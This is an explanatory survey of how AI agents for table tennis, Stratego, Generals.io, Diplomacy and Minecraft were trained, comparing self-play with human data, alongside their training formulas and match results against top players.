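Between February and April 2026, Ace played best-of-three matches against eight professionals with current or past world rankings. By Sony AI's account, it beat seven of them at least once:

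| Player | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75% in one session, 100% in another | No |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |

The wins against Kihara and Hirano are the strongest results, since both players were still in the women's top 31 and outside umpires were present. Ace was less consistent against men. After losing, Hirano guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because men with better serves or more power could get past its defence.

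Sony AI changed much of the system after April 2025:

- **Training data:** Ace practised against shots from the April matches and from later internal sessions with professionals. The researchers also used the new data to improve the simulator.
- **Networks:** The actor became about twice as large and the critic about eight times as large. One actor could now play nine kinds of shot, replacing a collection of separate networks.
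- **Anticipation:** A new reward encouraged Ace to move early to where it would hit the ball.
- **Serves:** A more efficient search found new serves, which the researchers tested with varied ball tosses in simulation so that fewer would fail on the real robot.
- **Arm:** The base became more than 4 kilograms lighter, and two joints received stronger motors.
- **Sensing:** The delay in detecting the ball fell from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5.

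Sony AI has not published ablations of these changes, so it is unknown how much each one contributed. It also has not tested Ace with a 230-millisecond delay. Ace slightly increased its speed advantage and relied on more human data than before.

Although Ace reacted faster than the professionals, in the 2026 matches it hit the ball only about as fast as they did and could not match their heaviest spin. Hirano found Ace's consistency and positioning difficult to play against, and said she could not read its intentions or put it under psychological pressure.

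The professionals in the 2026 matches were also new to Ace, and only Shiomi appears in more than one session. Dürr told Jacobs, in *Sony AI builds a table tennis robot that reacts faster than humans*, that professionals are very good at adapting to an opponent and finding its weaknesses. Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has beaten Ace and lost to it, noticed that it often answered complex spin with similar spin, but that its returns of simpler serves were easier to attack. A longer series against the same professionals would test whether they could use such habits to overcome its faster reactions.

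## Stratego and Generals.io: self-play without human games

Unlike table tennis, the board game Stratego and the browser game Generals.io have rules that a computer can simulate exactly. Agents for both have beaten top human players without learning from any human games.

DeepMind's 2022 Stratego agent already learned from scratch, and a later agent from university researchers played better after a small fraction of the practice. In Generals.io, the 2025 agent started from human games, while its successor used none and trained on hundreds of times more simulated play.

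### Why bluffing makes self-play unstable

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board and tries to capture the other's Flag. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal their pieces and the lower-ranked one leaves the board, with a few exceptions. For example, the weak Spy defeats the top-ranked Marshal if the Spy attacks.

A Stratego player can arrange their pieces in more than 10^33 ways, whereas a Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different hands. The most successful poker methods need more computation as the number of possible hands grows, so they are impractical for Stratego.

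Another reason the search methods that worked in Go fail in Stratego is that a good move depends on what the opponent believes as well as on the board. In one online game, DeepMind's agent chased a high-ranking piece with an unidentified Scout, one of its weakest pieces, as if the Scout were the Marshal. The opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy and lost the Spy. This bluff works only if the chasing piece is often the Marshal. If an agent starts bluffing more, its opponent learns to ignore the threat and bluffing becomes less useful, so self-play can cycle through the same strategies without improving.

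Researchers therefore often aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy gives a player the highest guaranteed average result against any opponent. In games like Stratego, such a strategy usually involves randomness, so that the opponent can't tell a bluff from a real threat.

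### DeepNash: expert play from scratch

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe DeepMind's agent, DeepNash. It started from random parameters and trained through self-play, without human games or search. To stop the cycling, the researchers changed the reward for each move:

modified reward = game reward − η · log[π(a) / π_ref(a)]

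Here π(a) is the current policy's probability of playing the chosen move, π_ref(a) is a fixed reference policy's probability of playing it, and η is 0.2. If the reference policy plays a move 25% of the time and the current policy plays it 50% of the time, the move reduces the agent's reward by 0.2 × log 2, or about 0.14, where a win is worth 1. The opponent receives the same kind of penalty, which is added to the agent's reward.

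The penalties pull both sides towards the reference, so training settles on a stable policy instead of cycling. That policy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. Perolat and colleagues cite a proof that an exact version of this process converges on a Nash equilibrium, though DeepNash's neural network can only approximate that version.

In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and placed third in the site's all-time Stratego ranking. Although it learned without human games, it had some human help. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, played against successive versions and found their weaknesses. The researchers also wrote rules to correct the agent during games. One assumed that a Spy would always attack a known Marshal beside it, so a piece that did not attack could not be the Spy. Another checked for obvious blunders up to two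 steps ahead and changed fewer than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns on Gravon.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, question how strong the Gravon opponents were. Most players had left the site by 2022, and its final ranking for that year lists only 25. The opponents also did not know that they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to probe it for weaknesses. Sokota and colleagues had built a rival agent, but DeepNash's results at the 2023 Stratego World Championship support their criticism. DeepNash played at an expert level there, but below the best players. It won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players who faced it.

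### Ataraxos: large steps early, small steps late

Ataraxos, the rival agent described in a 2026 *Nature* paper, also learned from scratch through self-play. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and both learn from the results of the same games.

DeepNash kept changing its reference policy. Ataraxos always uses the same reference for its moves, a player that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it, and gradually weakens the pull towards that player. Training adjusts the move network to reduce this loss:

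policy loss = −min(r · δ, clip(r) · δ) + 0.1 · KL(new, old) + α · KL(new, random)

The first term makes good moves more likely. The advantage, δ, is how much better or worse a move turned out than the network predicted, and r is the move's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. If a good move had a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 in one round of training does not improve this term further.

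KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference that kept AlphaStar close to human play. The second term discourages sudden changes from the previous policy, and the third discourages the network from moving too far from random play. The weight of the third term, α, falls as training goes on:

α = 0.05 / n^0.3

Here n is the number of training rounds so far. The weight starts at 0.05, drops to about 0.006 after 1,000 rounds and ends near 0.002 after roughly 42,000. The learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the network, stays at its maximum for about the first 2,300 rounds, then falls to a twentieth of that by round 35,000.

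Early in training, a strong pull towards random play damps the cycling, so the network can safely take large steps. A pull that strong would eventually stop it from learning precise strategies, so the researchers weaken the pull over time and shrink the steps to keep training stable. Sokota and colleagues compare the policy's randomness to a reserve of energy. The agent never developed its full strength if the pull weakened too slowly, and if it weakened too quickly, the agent improved fast at first but then became predictable and stopped learning.

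Ataraxos also skipped uninformative moves during training. It trained only on moves whose advantage had an absolute value of at least 0.01 and ranked in the top quarter. This made each round about 2.5 times as fast, and the agent learned more from each game, though the researchers say this second benefit needs further investigation.

### Guessing the hidden pieces

DeepNash used almost no search, because nobody knew how to search well with so much hidden information. Ataraxos searches before every move, using a third network, the belief network, to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces. This network was trained on Ataraxos's own games, where the identity of every piece is available, to predict the hidden pieces from only the information one player could have.

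During a match, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate possible arrangements of the hidden pieces. It then tries each legal move in these arrangements and plays on for 40 moves in total, using the move network for both sides. It runs about 1,000 of these simulations per turn and averages the values of the final positions to get an estimate, q, for each move. The new probability of a move is proportional to:

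(e^q · ρ^0.002 · π^0.02)^(1/0.022)

Here π is the move network's probability for the move, and ρ is the move's probability in random play. Suppose there are two legal moves, A and B, that are equally likely in random play. The network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, but the search estimates A's value at 0.10 and B's at 0.12. The formula raises B's probability to about 0.63. Ataraxos then chooses a move at random according to these probabilities, so it stays hard to predict.

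The search played well only with the original network's influence. On the researchers' Elo scale, the move network alone scored 2,095 and the full search scored 2,218. Removing the network's probabilities from the formula lowered the score to 1,733, because the search exploited quirks in its simulated opponent that real opponents did not share. Replacing the belief network with guesses based on random play lowered the score to 2,148, though its uncertainty range slightly overlaps the full search's.

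### Fifteen wins, one loss and four draws

Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4 against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four Stratego world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. They played the 20 games over three weeks, and Niemeijer received $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The researchers told him that the program would not adapt to him, so he could safely reuse any weakness he found.

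At the 2025 World Championship, Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games. Sokota and colleagues asked to play it against DeepNash, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The results against people are therefore the best available comparison:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Human games used in training | None | None |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
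| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| World Championship demonstration | 19 wins, 9 losses | 38 wins, 2 losses |

The estimate for DeepNash relies partly on one author's memory of how long training took. The figure for Ataraxos covers only the final training of its networks, not the earlier experiments. These uncertainties are far too small to explain the gap.

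Ataraxos used about a thirtieth of the games at about a five-hundredth of the cost, so each game was roughly 17 times cheaper. Part of that saving came from a simulator that runs on graphics chips and updates millions of board positions per second, and newer hardware probably helped too.

The Stratego systems never needed human games, and the later one needed less practice than its predecessor. But it still played 160 million games, which would take a person more than 40,000 years at ten games a day.

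Ataraxos also relied on human knowledge of the game. It used no hand-written corrections to its moves, but its input contained 455 board-sized grids of information and a record of the last 32 moves. Some grids record whether a piece has ever fled from a known Marshal or moved to protect another piece. Like the features that Wu restored in KataGo, these grids give the network useful facts it would otherwise have to learn.

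Niemeijer's 20 games against Ataraxos were a better test for weaknesses than DeepNash's one-off games on Gravon, but a much weaker test than the trained adversary that beat KataGo. Sokota and colleagues don't report training an adversary against Ataraxos.

### One method, separate networks for each game

The researchers also applied the method to three other games with hidden information. Barrage Stratego gives each player only eight pieces. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players can see everyone's cards except their own. In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game, one player competes against a team of two.

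| Game | Compared with | Result | Training of the main network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage Stratego | Three two-time world champions | Won all four 50-game series | 4 H100 chips for 12 days |
| Hanabi | Best earlier programs | Higher average scores with two, three, four and five players | 1 L40 chip for 2 days per version |
| Dou dizhu | PerfectDou and DouZero, two earlier programs | Beat both | 4 H100 chips for 2 days |

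In Barrage, the belief network was still training when the matches began, so the first three series used the move network without search. The network beat Niemeijer 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it beat him 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though he had already played 50 games against a similar opponent.

In Hanabi, search helped most when many players had to coordinate. In the five-player game, the team got a perfect score in 27% of games without search and 58% when every player used it. The Hanabi and dou dizhu results measure Ataraxos only against other programs, so they don't show how it compares with expert humans.

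The researchers trained separate networks for each game, so the Stratego network cannot play Hanabi. They also changed the method between games more than DeepMind had changed AlphaZero between chess, shogi and Go. For Hanabi, they used a different type of network from earlier work. For Barrage, they kept the learning rate for moves constant, which shows that lowering it over time, a central part of the Stratego method, was not necessary in every game.

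### Generals.io: starting from human games

Generals.io is a simpler real-time strategy game than StarCraft II. Two players each start with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23×23 cells. They build up armies, take territory and try to capture each other's general. Fog hides everything except a player's own cells and the cells next to them, but a scoreboard shows each side's total army size and land.

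The general produces a unit every second turn, and each cell a player owns gains a unit every 50 turns. Players can also spend 40 to 50 units to capture a castle, which then produces units as the general does. Capturing a castle strengthens a player in the long run but leaves them open to attack in the meantime.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, gave their agent three kinds of help:

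- It first learned to copy moves from 16,320 human games, each with at least one highly rated player.
- It then practised against its three most recent predecessors, so that it would learn to handle different styles.
- It received extra reward for having more land, units and castles than its opponent.

The copying agent could already beat mediocre players. Ordinary self-play then made it stronger but too aggressive, and opponents who defended well could beat it. The agent trained with the extra rewards won 71.9% of its games against the version without them. Adding the group of past opponents produced an agent that won 70.2% against the version with only the extra rewards.

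After 36 hours of self-play on one H100 chip, the final agent ranked among the top 25 players. It won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, previously the strongest bot, which follows hand-written strategies. It won only about 10% of its games against the top five players.

### Replacing human games with simulated ones

Straka (2026) explains in the blog post *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* that all three kinds of help made up for a lack of practice. An agent playing at random on a full-sized map almost never captures the enemy general, so it has almost no wins to learn from. The first agent got past this stage by copying people, and the extra rewards then helped it learn more from each of its limited number of games.

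The 2026 agent described in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* started from random parameters, played only against its current self and received reward only for winning or losing. AlphaStar, by contrast, trained against a league of opponents, and OpenAI Five also received rewards for intermediate progress.

Much more play replaced this help. The researchers rewrote the simulator to run on graphics chips, alongside the network and the training program. On one H200 chip, it could simulate 42.8 million turns per second with randomly chosen moves, about 4,900 times the peak speed of the old simulator on a 64-thread computer. Training was slower because the network had to choose the moves and learn from them.

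The agent trained for seven days on four H200 chips. The paper's settings imply that it played about 40 billion turns, or some 630 years at the game's normal speed. The blog post gives a higher total, 260 billion timesteps, which does not match those settings. By Straka's count, the 2025 agent had learned from about 143 million samples, equivalent to little more than two years of play.

More play alone did not solve the problem of getting a first win, so the researchers used a curriculum. At first they placed the two generals 2 to 6 steps apart, close enough for an agent moving at random to capture its opponent's by accident. Whenever the agent won at least 60% of its test games against a random opponent, they increased the distance. In the last of the five stages, the generals were 17 to 28 steps apart, as in the full game.

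The curriculum is also human help, because people recognised what made the game hard and designed an easier version. It worked because a very short game of Generals.io is won the same way as a long one. StarCraft II is harder to shorten, since a player must construct the right buildings before producing most units.

The Generals.io agent used two less compute-intensive techniques from Ataraxos. It trained only on the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, which let it complete about twice as many rounds of training in a day. In Stratego, this also helped the agent learn more from the same amount of play, but it didn't clearly do so in Generals.io. For matches, the agent used a running average of its network's parameters over recent training, which was 65 Elo points stronger on average than the latest version.

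They also kept hand-made memory features. The program records where the network last saw an enemy army or a castle and adds this to the input, so the network does not have to remember it.

### How strong the new agent was

The agent played on the public ladder for two months in 2026. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It also beat the two strongest humans: Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu by 32 to 18. These two records include some later games with the same network.

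The result against Mithraaaa is especially convincing because 256 games gave a top player plenty of time to look for weaknesses. The result against shimatetsu could more easily be luck, since an agent only as strong as shimatetsu would do at least that well about 3% of the time.

The new agent also beat its 2025 predecessor in 22 of 23 games and lost the other because of a connection failure. Generals.io therefore counts as a game where AI has shed human data. Doing without it took much more play and about 17 times as many chip-hours, whereas Ataraxos needed less of both than DeepNash.

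The researchers released their simulator and training code. By the time Straka wrote the blog post, other people were building on them and the agent had already slipped from first place to second.

### How much reward shaping still helped

The 2026 researchers tested reward shaping separately. They trained eight agents on smaller, 18×18 maps with one chip each. Four received reward only for the result, and four also received a reward for each change in a score called the potential, φ:

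extra reward = φ(after the turn) − φ(before the turn)

φ = 0.3 · log(army ratio) / log 1.6 + 0.3 · log(land ratio) / log 1.3

Each ratio divides the agent's total by its opponent's, and both fractions stay between −1 and 1. Suppose both players have 100 units and equal land, then the agent's army grows to 120. The agent's potential rises from 0 to 0.3 × log 1.2 / log 1.6, or about 0.12, and it receives that amount as extra reward. If it later loses the lead, it loses the same amount.

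The potential is zero at the start, when the players are equal, and the researchers set it to zero at the end, so the extra rewards add up to zero over a complete game. They give the agent earlier feedback without changing which strategy is best, which OpenAI Five's rewards did not guarantee.

After 24 hours, the agents with extra rewards led by 150 Elo points on average. After 48 hours, the average lead had shrunk to 90 points. Two of the four pairs of agents were practically level by then, while in the other two the agent with extra rewards still led by 152 and 219 points.

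The researchers suspect that the lead would shrink further with more play, since the final agent trained on roughly ten times as much. This is plausible, but they did not train a full-scale agent with the extra rewards or test whether starting from human games would still help at that scale. The final agent shows that superhuman play doesn't require reward shaping, but shaping might still have produced a stronger agent, or an equally strong one sooner.

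### One move every half second

Speed gave the new agent less of an advantage than in most real-time games. The rules of Generals.io limit every player, human or program, to one move per half-second turn, or 120 moves per minute, so the agent could not win battles with bursts of commands as AlphaStar had.

People can also queue several moves in advance. Straka and Schmid say that because players do this routinely, half a second is more than enough time to decide.

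The agent still had some advantage in reaction speed. On an ordinary laptop without a graphics chip, it typically chose a move in 32 milliseconds, so it could reconsider the whole map every turn. A person who has queued five moves has to notice a surprise attack and change the plan. Straka and Schmid had already observed that their 2025 agent, unlike most players, watched the entire grid and made useful moves far from the main fighting. Neither Generals.io paper tested an agent with a human-like reaction delay, so it is unclear how much faster reactions helped.

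## Diplomacy: why human data stayed

Stratego and Generals.io pit one player against another, and agents learned to beat top players at both without data from human games. Diplomacy has seven players who need one another's help. An agent that learned it from scratch in 2021 beat top players at a two-player version but was about average among people in the full game. The agents that did well with people in 2022 had all learned from human games, and since then no published agent appears to have matched them without such data.

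### Allies in a game with one winner

Diplomacy is a board game about the European powers of the early twentieth century. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, and wins by controlling 18 centres. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, help carry an army across water, or support another unit. One unit can't normally dislodge another without support, which may come from a different player.

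In the full game, players negotiate through private messages, called "press", before each turn, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In no-press Diplomacy they can't talk, so they signal through their moves, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit without being asked.

Many games end in a draw, so researchers usually score them by the number of centres, C, that each player holds:

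score = C² / (sum of every player's C²)

If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score about 66%, 23% and 11%. The average score across all seven players is always one seventh, or 14.3%.

The scores in Diplomacy add up to 100%, so a player can gain only if another loses. But two players can both gain from a third's losses, which is why players in this zero-sum game still have to form coalitions, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out.

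### Why self-play is safe with two players

An equilibrium strategy, like the one DeepNash aimed for in Stratego, cannot lose on average in a balanced game between two rivals. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average, whatever the opponent's habits. An agent can therefore find such a strategy by playing itself, without knowing how people play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play could in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough compute and memory. They count Dota 2 as one of these games because OpenAI Five's heroes shared all their information and so acted as one player.

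The guarantee no longer holds when a player needs a partner. Suppose an English unit holds Belgium, and France and Germany each have a unit next to it. They want to drive the English unit out and don't mind which of them moves in.

| | Germany attacks | Germany supports France |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks | Both attacks fail | Belgium falls |
| France supports Germany | Belgium falls | Nothing happens |

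Either France attacks Belgium with Germany's support, or Germany attacks with France's. Both conventions are good, and neither ally can do better by abandoning one alone. If self-play happens to settle on France attacking, the agent's copies take Belgium every time. But if the agent plays Germany beside a person who expects Germany to attack, both units offer support and neither moves. More self-play would not fix this, because the copies already agree with one another and the rules don't favour either convention.

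Language is the extreme case, because nothing in self-play leads agents that develop their own signals to use English. Self-play agents have also played badly with human partners in Hanabi, a game without conversation.

### DORA: superhuman with two players, average with seven

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent that Facebook's AI researchers trained without human games or reward shaping. One network proposes a shortlist of orders for each player, and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. DORA calculates an approximate equilibrium among these orders, plays it, and trains both networks on the result, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its search.

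A player often has more than 10^20 possible sets of orders on a turn, so the shortlist can easily miss a crucial one. In one position, only two of Austria's possible replies threatened France, and random sampling would find each of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore started with sets of orders that already looked good, changed the orders of a few neighbouring units, and kept a variation if it did better. It did this without the human replays that AlphaStar had relied on to find good strategies among a vast number of actions.

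The researchers first tested DORA on a popular two-player variant, France against Austria. Top players could practise against it as much as they liked before their official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side. Adjusted for luck, its overall score was 78%. But DORA had only approximated an equilibrium, and an adversary trained specifically against it won about 90% of games.

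In the seven-player game, the researchers tested one agent against six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier agent, had learned from human games. The "human-started agent" used DORA's learning method but began with networks trained on human games.

| Lone agent | Six opponents | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
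| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

The match between the two versions of DORA is the best evidence that conventions matter. They came from the same method with different random seeds, yet each did badly among copies of the other. If one were simply weaker, the other should have scored above 14.3%.

### Keeping the agent close to human play

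Training an agent on human games first does not help much if it later drifts away from human play. Bakhtin and colleagues found that even agents that started by copying human play drifted away from it during self-play. Among the agents in the table that started this way, the best avoided some of the drift because the researchers never updated the network that proposed its orders in training games.

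Human-regularised learning instead penalises the drift directly. Each player maximises:

expected reward − λ · KL(π, τ)

Here π is the player's policy, and τ is a fixed policy learned by copying human games. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in AlphaStar's penalty. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. For given estimates Q(a) of the reward from each action, the best policy makes the probability of an action proportional to:

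τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Suppose France can either support an ally, for an expected score of 0.20, or attack it, for 0.25. People in this position support the ally 80% of the time and attack 20%.

| λ | Chance of supporting | Chance of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.0001 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

Always attacking has a divergence of log(1/0.2), or about 1.61, from the human policy. When λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.16, more than the 0.05 that attacking gains. When λ is 0.01, the penalty is 0.016, so attacking is worthwhile.

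A large λ is useful for predicting what people will do, and a small one for choosing a strong reply. Diplodocus, the agent that Bakhtin and colleagues built with this method in 2022, uses both. To predict the players' moves, it draws each player's λ from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, so some simulated players are more calculating than others. It then picks its own orders with λ at 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more human.

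The penalty in AlphaStar was there mainly to help the agent explore. In Diplomacy, the agent also uses the human policy to predict which conventions its allies are likely to follow, because it could not discover these through self-play alone.

### Diplodocus against 62 people

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Diplodocus-High had trained with a stronger average pull towards human play than Diplodocus-Low. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games, and accounts for their opponents and the powers they played.

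| Participant | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 32 |

BRBot had learned the best reply to a direct copy of human play. Its sixth place suggests that even a simple use of human games helps a lot. The margins of error were about four percentage points for the top three agents, so the tournament did not establish that Diplodocus was better than the best human players, or even better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA was much larger than these margins.

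Three expert players then reviewed games without knowing which agent had played. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another thought it very weak. The third saw moves that were unexpected from a person and stronger than a person's, so staying near human play did not limit it to human ideas.

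The experts' comments on DORA partly support the explanation based on conventions. One noticed that DORA, playing Turkey, kept acting as if Russia would not attack. But the experts also criticised its tactics, and one saw avoidable blunders even when it was working alone. DORA's poor result may therefore be partly due to weak play, which more training could reduce.

### What Cicero learned from human messages

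Cicero, which Meta also introduced in 2022, played the full game, including messages between players. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues used records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of them included conversations, with 12.9 million messages in total.

Cicero's language model first learned from internet text. The researchers then trained it to predict the messages in these games from the board, the recent moves and the conversation so far. They also labelled each message with the moves it implied, so the model learned how people put a plan into words. For example, if the plan was to enter Bulgaria with a partner's help, the model could politely ask for that support.

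A separate planning system chose the plan using human-regularised learning, with a version of the human policy that took the conversation into account. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and pulled back its own. When England instead refused angrily, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% probability and kept its armies on the coast.

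Self-play improved Cicero's estimates of which positions were good, but its practice games contained no conversations because simulating them would have taken too much computation. Cicero relied on a policy trained on human games to capture how conversation affects people's moves. Other programs checked each message before Cicero sent it and blocked many that were nonsensical, contradicted its plan or revealed too much.

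Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 different people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Its opponents did not know they were playing an AI. Negotiation lasted only five minutes a turn, and the researchers suspect this time pressure helped hide Cicero's occasional mistakes, so games with longer negotiations could be harder for it.

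A later analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, cited in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), found that Cicero owed its success more to strategy than to communication, so it is less clear how much the 12.9 million messages contributed to its score. But Cicero's strategy also depended on human games, through the policy that predicted other players' moves.

### Language models need less Diplomacy data

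General-purpose language models have since reduced the need for specialised training. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adapted one to no-press Diplomacy. The agent, also called DipLLM, chooses orders one unit at a time, with about 26 options at each step instead of an enormous number of combinations. In games among several kinds of agent, it scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, with neither using search. It trained on an estimated 1.5% as much game data as Cicero, a figure based partly on the number of graphics chips used to train Cicero.

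That saving is mainly in the amount of practice, and DipLLM still depended on human games. Its training data came from games played by DipNet, an older agent that learned by copying people, and DipNet also supplied the human policy for the regularised search. The researchers tested DipLLM only against other programs, so its lead over Cicero does not show that it would do better with people.

Duffy and colleagues had language models play the full game, including messages between players, without any Diplomacy training. They tested each model as France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher. The models spent many turns holding their positions until the researchers rewrote the instructions to demand attacks. With the most aggressive version, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three.

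In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the large language model Qwen3-235B on the full game through reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for gaining supply centres and, slightly, for sending messages, and did not penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. Performance improved in one of the two runs they analysed. The habits that changed during training included speaking as Napoleon and switching languages mid-conversation. The researchers aimed to understand such changes and did not measure how well people could work with the trained model.

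This work shows that an agent can play Diplomacy with far fewer Diplomacy records, or none. But as in StarCraft II, the models had already learned from human writing, which here taught them English and much about how people bargain. The results also come from games against other programs, so they do not overturn the conclusion that an agent needs some form of human data to do well among people.

### Could better coordination replace human data?

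Researchers in zero-shot coordination try to build agents that cooperate with partners they have never met. If their methods worked well enough, an agent might not need records of human play.

One approach is to train with many different simulated partners. In the Belgium example, an agent that had trained with both conventions could observe which one a new ally follows and adapt. The method in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) similarly learns several types of partner and works out during play which type it has met. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates more variety by blocking some situations during training, and reports good results with human partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies the environment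 as well as the partners.

Another approach discourages arbitrary conventions. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) train agents to attend to the same noticeable objects, so they coordinate using things any partner can see. To decide who should attack Belgium, the allies might look for a feature of the board that makes one of them the obvious choice.

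These methods weaken the claim that self-play must fail with people, but the evidence comes from much simpler games. The 2025 adaptive method worked with people in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also tested its agent with people, in a small kitchen game where partners could not always see each other. Both players in these games want the same result, whereas a Diplomacy ally may be lying and will become a rival if the alliance succeeds. A Diplomacy agent also has little time to learn about six strangers, since games in the Diplodocus tournament lasted only about 20 rounds of movement.

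In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues judged that no method of this kind had matched people in a large cooperative game, and newer results have not yet changed that. A better method might still remove the need for human records in no-press Diplomacy, because an agent could work out some sensible alliances from the board alone. Human data is much harder to avoid when players exchange messages. An agent can't learn English from the rules of Diplomacy, so it has to learn it from people, through old games, other writing or conversation during play.

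## Minecraft and general game-playing agents: human data at a larger scale

Diplomacy agents needed human data because they had to cooperate with people. A Minecraft player can work alone, but the game gives beginners so little guidance that most agents have learned it from people too. Since 2022, researchers have also used human data beyond replays of a single game, including online videos, recordings from more than a thousand games, and the text that language models learn from.

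Minecraft is set in a randomly generated world of blocks, where players gather materials and craft them into tools. The game has no score, so researchers set their own goals, usually mining a diamond. That takes an iron pickaxe, which requires a chain of other items: logs, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace and an iron ingot. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to mine a diamond.

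### VPT: copying from online video

People have posted a huge amount of Minecraft video online, but a video doesn't show which keys the player pressed, so an agent has no actions to copy. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI recovered them:

1. Contractors played the game while software recorded their screens, keys and mouse movements.
2. The researchers used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a labelling model, which infers each action from the frames before and after it.
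3. The labelling model filled in the actions for about 70,000 hours of online video.
4. The researchers trained VPT to copy the labelled video, a form of behaviour cloning.

Labelling is easier than playing because the labelling model is given the video that follows each action. If a block appears in front of the player, the player must have just placed it. VPT has to choose the action before the block appears, so it has to learn what players are trying to do. The labelling model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly, and later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings would have been enough to train it.

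With copying alone, VPT was a weak player, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour compared with the contractors' 5.44. The researchers trained it further on videos of the early game, and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The reinforcement learning took about 1.3 million ten-minute attempts, or more than 20 years of play. After this training, VPT found a diamond in almost 20% of attempts and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal and time limit found a diamond in 15% of attempts and made the pickaxe in 12%.

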